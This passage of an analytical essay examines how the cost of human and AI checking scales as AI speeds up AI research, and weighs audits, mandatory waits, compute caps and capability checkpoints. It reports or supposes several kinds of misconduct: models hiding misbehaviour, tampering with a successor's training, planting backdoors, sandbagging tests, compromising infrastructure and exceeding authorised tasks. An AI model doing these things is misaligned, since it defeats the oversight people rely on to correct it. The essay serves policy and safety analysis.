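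The length of an output is also a poor guide to the time needed to check it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess. More capable models can help with the checking, but they can also lead researchers into unfamiliar fields. Even with an average k of 0.1, a few checks could therefore take longer than the work itself, and one such check on the critical path could hold up a whole generation.

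Researchers have measured the computing cost most directly in mathematics. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, had small language models solve competition problems and check the solutions. If each solution gets V checks, and one check uses λ times as much computing as one solution, the total for S solutions is

computing = S × (1 + λV)

In the main experiments, solutions could run to 1,024 tokens and checks to 2,048, so λ was 2. A solution with 32 checks used 65 times as much compute as an unchecked one, so k was 64 in compute. In calendar time, k was only about 2, because the checks could all run at once and each took about twice as long as a solution.

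The model could instead have produced many solutions and chosen the most common answer, without checking any of them. Checking needed eight times as much computing to match this method, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%. On the hardest problems, checking improved results by up to 30%. The best number of checks per solution also rose with the computing budget, so k rose too.

These numbers are probably too high as estimates of the effort needed to check AI research. The models were small and are now very old, and the problems were so short that explaining what was wrong with a solution could take longer than writing it. A research agent may work for hours and run many experiments before it produces a change that an AI reviewer can read in ten minutes.

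However, a stronger system showed the same tendency. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs and checks them for flaws. For the hardest problems, it wrote 64 candidate proofs and checked each one 64 times, making 4,096 checks. It then revised the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping if a proof passed all 64 checks. Even if each check had taken only a tenth as much computing as writing a proof, the first round would have used 6.4 times as much computing for checking as for writing. DeepSeek increased the computing used for checks as the model improved, because a single check could miss the subtler errors in its harder proofs.

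In return, people had less to do. Mathematicians had scored proofs by hand to train the checker, which took longer as the proofs became harder. The company then had AI analyze each proof many times and check whether the reported flaws were real. Doubtful cases could go to experts or be discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and spot checks found that its scores agreed well with experts' judgments. Here k rose in computing while h fell, which benefits a developer that is shorter on time than on chips.

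Delegated checking works only while extra checks find extra faults. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that using an AI checker to guide the search for a solution became less effective as problems grew more complex, because the checker failed. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also warns that verifying a solution may be at least as complex as producing it. Both papers tested models far behind today's, but better checkers alone don't remove either problem, because the solutions they have to check also get harder.

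Safety may be especially difficult to check at a constant cost. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could speed up safety research less than capability research because progress in safety is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a way to find out. If the burden of correcting a model's faults grows as its capability raised to the power α, then α decides what happens to the relative cost:

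| α | Burden after a tenfold gain in capability | Burden relative to capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | Falls by 37% |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times | Rises by 58% |

For the burden to stay proportional while every model meets the same safety standard, α must be 1 or less. If α is 1.2, three tenfold gains would quadruple the relative burden. The paper also notes that undetected failures add nothing to the burden, although they widen the gap between how aligned a model looks and how aligned it is. A developer whose burden stays low may therefore have found an efficient way to check its models, or it may be missing more of their failures.

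### Requalification and repairs

A developer also has to count the time people spend requalifying AI reviewers, since evidence about one reviewer may not apply to its replacement. If this took nine days per generation, h would return to ten and the careful developer's fifth cycle would be 10.1 times as long as the rival's, a slightly higher multiple than without delegation. Requalifying every third generation would reduce the average to three days and the multiple to 4.7.

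The essay *Automation collapse* argues that much of this human work will remain. If people rely on empirical tests to validate AI-developed alignment methods, they will still have to do the safety assurance themselves, much as they would for methods written by people. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to reduce the human part step by step. People first confirm that agents able to do experimental alignment work are not scheming. The agents then help build a more sophisticated safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for each new generation. People hand over the main responsibility only when agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task. Until then, h includes the time people need to assess each safety case, which may rise as the cases become more sophisticated.

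People may not be able to hold their own effort constant either. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a fixed amount of human oversight keeps alignment steady as long as the gap between what AI can do and what people can verify stays the same. If people abandon oversight while there is a gap, alignment decays exponentially. More computing power widens the gap, so people would have to provide more oversight to keep alignment steady.

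The formula also leaves out the time needed to repair problems that a check finds. If one generation in ten needed a 14-day repair, repairs would add an average of 1.4 days per generation, more than the human check itself. The fifth cycle would then take 3.3 times as long as the rival's instead of twice as long. AI could carry out many repairs quickly, but serious ones may involve decisions by people in several organisations.

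Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gives an example. After incidents in outside organisations' test environments, the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It also began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, and asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with weaker cyber protections to commit to certain precautions. The extra monitoring raises k for every later generation, and reaching agreement with the outside testers takes as long as they need.

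### Liang's novelty bottleneck

Liang argues that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or drops to a constant, with nothing in between. If so, a developer that delegated 90% of its checking would have a smaller bill that still grew with the work. Liang's model, published in March 2026, divides a task into E small decisions. An agent cannot predict what people want for a fraction ν of these, which Liang calls novel. People have to specify what they want, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into parts. Total human effort is

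H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing, per decision. Better agents make the terms in brackets smaller. But if any of them stays above zero, doubling the task doubles the effort. Effort becomes constant only if all four fall to zero.

The result depends on five assumptions, and Liang explains what would happen if each failed:

| Assumption | If it fails |
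|---|---|
| Decisions are independent | One general instruction can settle many decisions, so effort may grow more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The jump to a constant is less sharp, but effort still grows with the task |
| Checking requires inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs can make the effort of checking constant |
| People know what they want in advance | In exploratory work they find out as they go, so effort grows at least as fast as the task |
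| Agents do not learn during a task | Effort could grow only with the logarithm of the task |

Liang admits that these assumptions build in the proportional growth, and that the prediction of no middle ground is the one most likely to be wrong. The assumption about checking is already doubtful. Reading a random sample of fixed size keeps the effort constant without formal proof when the faults are common, though not when the fault is a single backdoor.

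Some novel work has also reached the constant regime. Liang expects human effort to stay constant when people can state a goal completely and a machine can verify the result. The computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof fits this description. Liang places frontier research with no such test at the other extreme, and that includes most decisions about whether a new model is safe.

Even the constant regime does not keep the cost of care proportional for a developer in a race. Because h is a constant amount of human effort per generation, h/w grows as w shrinks. Liang's model describes how effort changes as tasks get bigger, but the proportional-cost claim also has to hold as the same task gets faster.

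The model also separates human effort from calendar time. A bigger team finishes sooner, but its members have to coordinate and combine their output. With the best team size, Liang finds that calendar time grows with the square root of the task's size, so a task twice as large takes 41% longer, although total effort doubles. In one example with illustrative numbers, a team without AI works fastest with 100 people. Agents that make each person ten times as productive reduce the best size to 18, but the project takes only 45% less time because there is much more output to combine. The model suggests that a developer can shorten h for a while by adding reviewers, but that faster agents make large review teams harder to coordinate.

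### What Anthropic spends

Public data on spending come mainly from Anthropic. In its September report on the pace of AI development, the company said about 6% of its research computing went to safety. IT之家 notes that the figures cover one week in July 2026. It also relays Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't show the total effort put into safety.

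The figure measures computing rather than time, so it does not show that k = 0.06. Checks that use 6% of a company's chips could add almost no time to a generation or double its length. The figure also includes research into new safety methods, which need not delay any particular model. Finally, it reflects how much computing the company used, which may be more or less than a proper check would need.

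Safety's share of research computing also depends on what a company counts as safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and let independent auditors verify the disclosures. In their hypothetical example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research, 4% for other research, including safety, and 4% for classifiers that screen for misuse. Safety makes up at most 6% of research computing if the classifiers are excluded. Counting them as safety research would raise that maximum to 11%, even though the company's use of computing power would not change.

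To measure k, a developer would have to record how long each generation waited for AI checks and divide that by how long the work took. To see whether k was constant, it would need this figure for several generations, along with evidence that the checks still caught as many faults. Some of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would help, such as having companies track how researchers divide their time, how computing power is distributed, and how often reviews of past work reveal errors that oversight missed. They also recommend comparing how much AI speeds up safety teams with how much it speeds up other teams, which would test fairly directly whether the cost of care stays proportional.

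### When checking pays for itself

So far the rival has paid nothing for skipping its checks, but faults cost it time too. A coding agent can fix a bug in minutes if a reviewer finds it before the code merges. If the bug spoils a training run, the developer may have to repeat the run. By Anthropic's estimate, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports, automatic review would have stopped about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents from reaching users. If checks save a fraction s of the work, the careful developer's multiple becomes

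1 + k − s + h/w

With k = 0.1 and s = 0.05, finding faults early would offset half of the slowdown from the AI checks. If s were larger than k, delegated checking would speed up research before counting the human part of the checking. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that alignment work can similarly leave developers with a better system than they would have had without it. For example, DeepSeek used its proof checker's verdicts to train the model that wrote the proofs. That model then scored 118 out of 120 on a university mathematics competition where the best human score was 90.

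Savings of this kind shrink with the work, so they offset k but not h/w. Stoppages don't shrink with the work, because people have to investigate them and decide when to restart. A two-week stoppage, like OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning in July, adds about 16% to a 90-day cycle but lasts more than 12 times as long as the fifth generation's work.

In the example with k = 0.1 and h = 1, the careful developer breaks even if its checks prevent a 14-day stoppage often enough:

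| Generation | Time spent on checks (days) | Share of generations in which checks must prevent a stoppage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 71% |
| 2 | 4 | 29% |
| 3 | 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 10% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 8% |

So if recovering from an incident still takes human time, the argument that care saves at least as much time as it takes gets stronger as the work speeds up. A developer could more easily believe that checks prevent a long stoppage in one generation out of twelve than in most generations. Nobody has published the rate. It has to count only the stoppages that checks would prevent, because checks can fail. OpenAI's agents, for example, compromised its infrastructure even though the company monitors them.

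A rival could also keep working while AI patches the immediate problem, which would save most of the two weeks but leave the cause unfixed. Some faults wouldn't interrupt its work at all. A model that secretly tampers with its successor's training may still do excellent research, so a developer that counts only lost days has little reason to run the checks that would catch it.

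## Holding AI research to a pace people can check

A developer could also keep the human checks and limit the pace of research to what they allow. If each generation of models takes at least 100 days, ten days of checking take up at most 10% of the cycle, however capable the models become. The developer then doesn't need an AI reviewer whose honesty nobody can establish.

Slowing the loop also prolongs human control, even if the checks don't improve, because there are fewer handovers per year at which a misaligned model could go undetected. With a 5% chance of failure per handover, the half-life of human control was 3.7 years for 100-day generations and four and a half months for ten-day ones.

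Extra time may also be more useful now than it used to be. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive, cheat and break into systems. Amodei thinks that one or two more years of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But slower AI progress could also delay cures for diseases like the one that killed Amodei's father, which became curable a few years after his death.

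### Decisions reserved for people

The simplest way to keep people in charge of the pace is to list the decisions that no AI system may make. Pistillo and colleagues suggest candidates such as starting an expensive training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, and loosening the monitoring of agents. The list could also include choosing which version of a model to develop further.

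Such a list sets a minimum cycle time. If a generation needs five decisions reserved for people, made one after another, and each takes two days, the cycle takes at least ten days. Faster AI can't reduce that minimum, though a company can reduce it by removing decisions from the list or making them carelessly.

Pistillo and colleagues also list shutting down agents or training runs among the decisions that could be reserved for people. This seems a mistake if it means that only a person may stop a run, because agents can keep doing harm until someone acts. A company could let an automated monitor stop a run at once and require a person to approve the restart.

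It is unclear which decisions companies would reserve for humans however capable their agents became. Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it was considering human review and approval of "certain decisions", but didn't name them. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes committing a lot of computing power to a project, but omits relaxing the monitoring of agents.

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to test approvers with flawed proposals and to disclose every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people. They also want companies to disclose how much computing power agents can use without asking. This matters because an agent with a high enough limit could, without any sign-off, pursue a line of research that no person chose.

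### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield would go further and stop work when the people responsible for it don't understand it. In their proposed comprehension audits, independent auditors question a team about one of its "contributions", such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

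The auditors first learn the company's systems, much as a new engineer would. They then follow its code changes, experiments and upcoming approvals, and choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because they seem to have received little human attention. They study a contribution before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice so nobody has time to cram.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody can explain each important part. How well they must understand it depends on the subject:

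| Understanding required | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep | Design, behaviour of the code, how the team did the research |
| Good familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour |

The bottom row doesn't require teams to explain more about modern AI models than the field as a whole can, which addresses the objection that nobody fully understands these models.

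The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if its answers are adequate on every part the auditors examined. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area and a deadline for closing it. A team with even one critical gap fails. The grade depends on what people understood when they approved the work, so learning it afterwards doesn't count. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team passes despite taking a shortcut to meet a deadline, because it can explain what it put off. Another team answers general design questions well but fails on a follow-up question.

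After a failure, the team must stop developing the contribution until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. Until then, the company may not release anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline, partly to give them less reason to cheat.

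Auditors can detect a common problem by examining only a random sample. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance if one contribution in ten would fail. Two auditors could finish the pilot in about three months. It would take about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting preparation and access.

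That is a small commitment for a company with thousands of employees. But at two audits a week, 22 audits take 11 weeks, which is almost eight generations if a generation takes ten days. The audits could show that a company was losing its understanding of its own work, but they would probably miss any particular flaw. To examine every generation properly, the company would need many more auditors or longer generations.

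No laboratory has tried the idea, and the grading rules are untested. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may also hesitate to fail it. Even an honest pass shows only that people understand what the auditors asked about. A team could explain its design perfectly and still not know that an agent had hidden a backdoor in the code.

### A required wait before a new model joins research

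Governments could also make every developer wait before using a new model to build its successor. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Research would continue with older models in the meantime. People would have those nine months to find faults in the new model before it could tamper with its successor, and the public would probably get to use it before companies used it for AI research.

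Amodei wants a shorter wait. The essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which Amodei said could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

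A wait that applies to everyone removes much of the reward for skipping checks. Suppose the wait lasts D days, people do their h days of checks during it, and work on the next generation starts when both are over. Then

careful cycle/rival's cycle = (w + the longer of h and D)/(w + D)

If D is at least as long as h, the ratio is 1. In the fifth generation of the original example, the careful developer took 11.1 days and its rival took 1.1. With a 14-day wait, both take 15.1 days, so the rival saves no time by skipping human review. A careful developer therefore has a commercial reason to want the wait required by law.

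The length of the wait determines which checks there is time for and how often a gain in research ability can feed back into research. The table assumes that building a model takes no time, so the actual number of feedback rounds would be lower than it shows.

| Wait | Most feedback rounds in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |
| 9 months | 1.3 |

Two weeks is enough for the ten days of checks in the example, but not for the 20 business days in the European code of practice. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came out almost four months after the date it covered, so even 90 days might not be enough for a thorough outside assessment.

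To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. The rule should be easier to accept for people who doubt that AI will speed up research much, because if they are right, it will have little effect on companies. But the wait only makes time for checks, and a company could let the 14 days pass without examining anything.

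### Caps on computing and risk

AI Futures Project also proposes limiting the computing power used to make models more capable. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Raising the customers' share to 100% would amount to a pause.

In the hypothetical company that Larsen and Dean describe, capability research uses 64% of the computing power, so a 5% cap would cut the computing power for that research to about a thirteenth. If research slowed in proportion, the 3.3 days of work in the example's fourth generation would take about 43. Ten days of human checks would then take up 19% of the cycle instead of 75%. But if each new model still tripled the speed of the work, checks would again take up 75% of the cycle between two and three generations later. A fixed cap would delay research only once,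 so regulators would have to keep tightening it to hold the pace steady. AI Futures Project accepts that capping research at a constant share of computing power gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less, and recommends that governments measure capabilities and adjust the shares.

Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, and much research mixes the two. To address this, AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results of their required safety research and most of the code. A company that used the computing power reserved for safety research to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies would keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments, which could make the results less relevant to their best models. The group would therefore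 start with a 5% minimum and raise it once the rules worked.

A government could cap risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a limit, for example 1% a month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total chance of a catastrophe would be about 42%. AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high and compares it with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It bases the 1% limit on the assumptions that development at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI takeover and that the United States could lower this to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

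A risk cap would reward a company for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design, which a computing cap does not. But a risk cap would depend on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked.

### Capability checkpoints

Under a capability checkpoint, a developer whose model reaches a set level of ability has to show that its safeguards are good enough before going further. Bodkin and colleagues list capability checkpoints among the proposals in Amodei's September essay. In that essay, Amodei writes that pacing means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Pacing in this sense doesn't mean halting training.

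*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out an early scheme of this kind. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and tells the other developers, which pause related work too. They resume only after studying the new capability and putting adequate precautions in place. Unlike a fixed wait, this scheme doesn't delay research while models remain harmless, and it can hold back a dangerous model for as long as people need.

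A capability threshold works only if the tests are accurate, and a developer in a hurry could train its models to do badly on them. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training a model further on research tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears. Choosing the threshold is also difficult. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people are worried about.

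### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI held back its own development several times in 2026. After the two-week pause in July and the restrictions on Astra in August, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, in September. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

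This is good evidence that a large developer will give up a release when a check goes badly. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model for research.

Parekh reports that Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so delaying it delays both internal use of the model and its public release.

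Both companies have also given outside assessors access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

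Amodei compares such assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The assessors' job is to verify that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment, but he does not list stopping a training run among their duties.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much such assessments depend on their terms. It was heavily redacted, and Pistillo and colleagues report that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. A cap on computing power would depend on this kind of check. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run.

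### Legal deadlines and a shrinking cycle

AI laws set deadlines in days and years, regardless of how fast research moves. *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), by the news site The Paypers, says that from January 2027 large developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires reports within 15 days. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an Illinois law that is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

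The table converts these periods into generations of models:

| Legal period | Six-month cycle | One-month cycle | Ten-day cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 15 days (California) | 0.08 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| One year (Illinois audits) | 2 | 12 | 36 |

If a new generation of models arrives every six months, an annual audit covers two models, and the auditors could examine both. If one arrives every month, the audit covers 12, and a fault introduced just after one audit could pass through all of them before the next. Auditors can still check whether the company followed its procedures each time by sampling its records, much as financial auditors sample a year of transactions. But by the time they find a broken procedure, the models it let through may have built many others.

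Incident reports remain more useful as development cycles shorten, because a three-day deadline is a small part of any cycle that a developer is likely to reach soon. But if each generation took ten days, a California developer could finish a successor to the model involved before its report was due. European law sets no fixed deadline and instead requires reports on serious incidents "without undue delay", as Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. Regulators could interpret this more strictly as cycles shorten, but companies are less certain what it requires.

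The consequence of an evaluator missing a deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would require a government evaluation before a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluator couldn't block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. If models arrived faster, more of them would be released without a full evaluation. To hold developers to a pace people can check, the law would have to bar release until the evaluation was finished.

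### Slowing alone

The main objection is that a developer that slows down alone gives up its lead. In the original example, the rival finishes its fifth generation on day 134, when a developer that takes 100 days over every generation would be about a third of the way through its second. If the rival is less careful, the most powerful models belong to the company that checks them least, and the slowdown may have made the world more dangerous.

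Anthropic's reason in June for not stopping on its own was that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors" catch up, as quoted in Wealth Professional's *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO*. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions and others could verify that they had stopped. EM360Tech adds that the terms would have to specify when the pause begins and ends and who checks compliance.

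Sceptics answered that these conditions are so hard to meet that Anthropic had promised very little. Tom's Hardware quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa: "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Anthropic's report a "bait and switch" because it showed people coding faster with AI rather than a system improving itself. The Council on Foreign Relations likened the proposal to an extremely complex form of arms control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the commercial race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

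The delayed pretraining and the 14-day wait weaken the charge that Anthropic will do nothing until everyone else does. Both came after the June criticism, and neither depends on what rivals do. But 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, which suggests the fear of falling behind still limits what the company will do alone.

A law that binds every developer in a country would remove that fear within the country. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI argues that democratic processes, not any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab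 Employee Open Letter* that both companies endorsed it.

An agreement between countries would also need a way to catch cheating. AI development leaves fewer physical traces than a weapons programme. AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside the companies would be enough to enforce rules within the United States. For an international agreement, the group would add hardware in data centres to verify what the chips are doing, and efforts to prevent secret chip stockpiles. Much of the verification hardware doesn't exist yet.

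A country that is ahead could instead use part of its lead for checking. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. If checking each generation took ten days, a year would be long enough to check 36 generations.

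People who favour slowing down disagree about whether that is enough. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that getting the risks that low would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed.

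The size of the lead also depends on security. AI Futures Project argues that American companies are far from able to keep a determined government out, so if a company races ahead, China may steal its best model soon after it is finished. Companies that used a slowdown to protect their models might end up with a larger lead than if they had raced.
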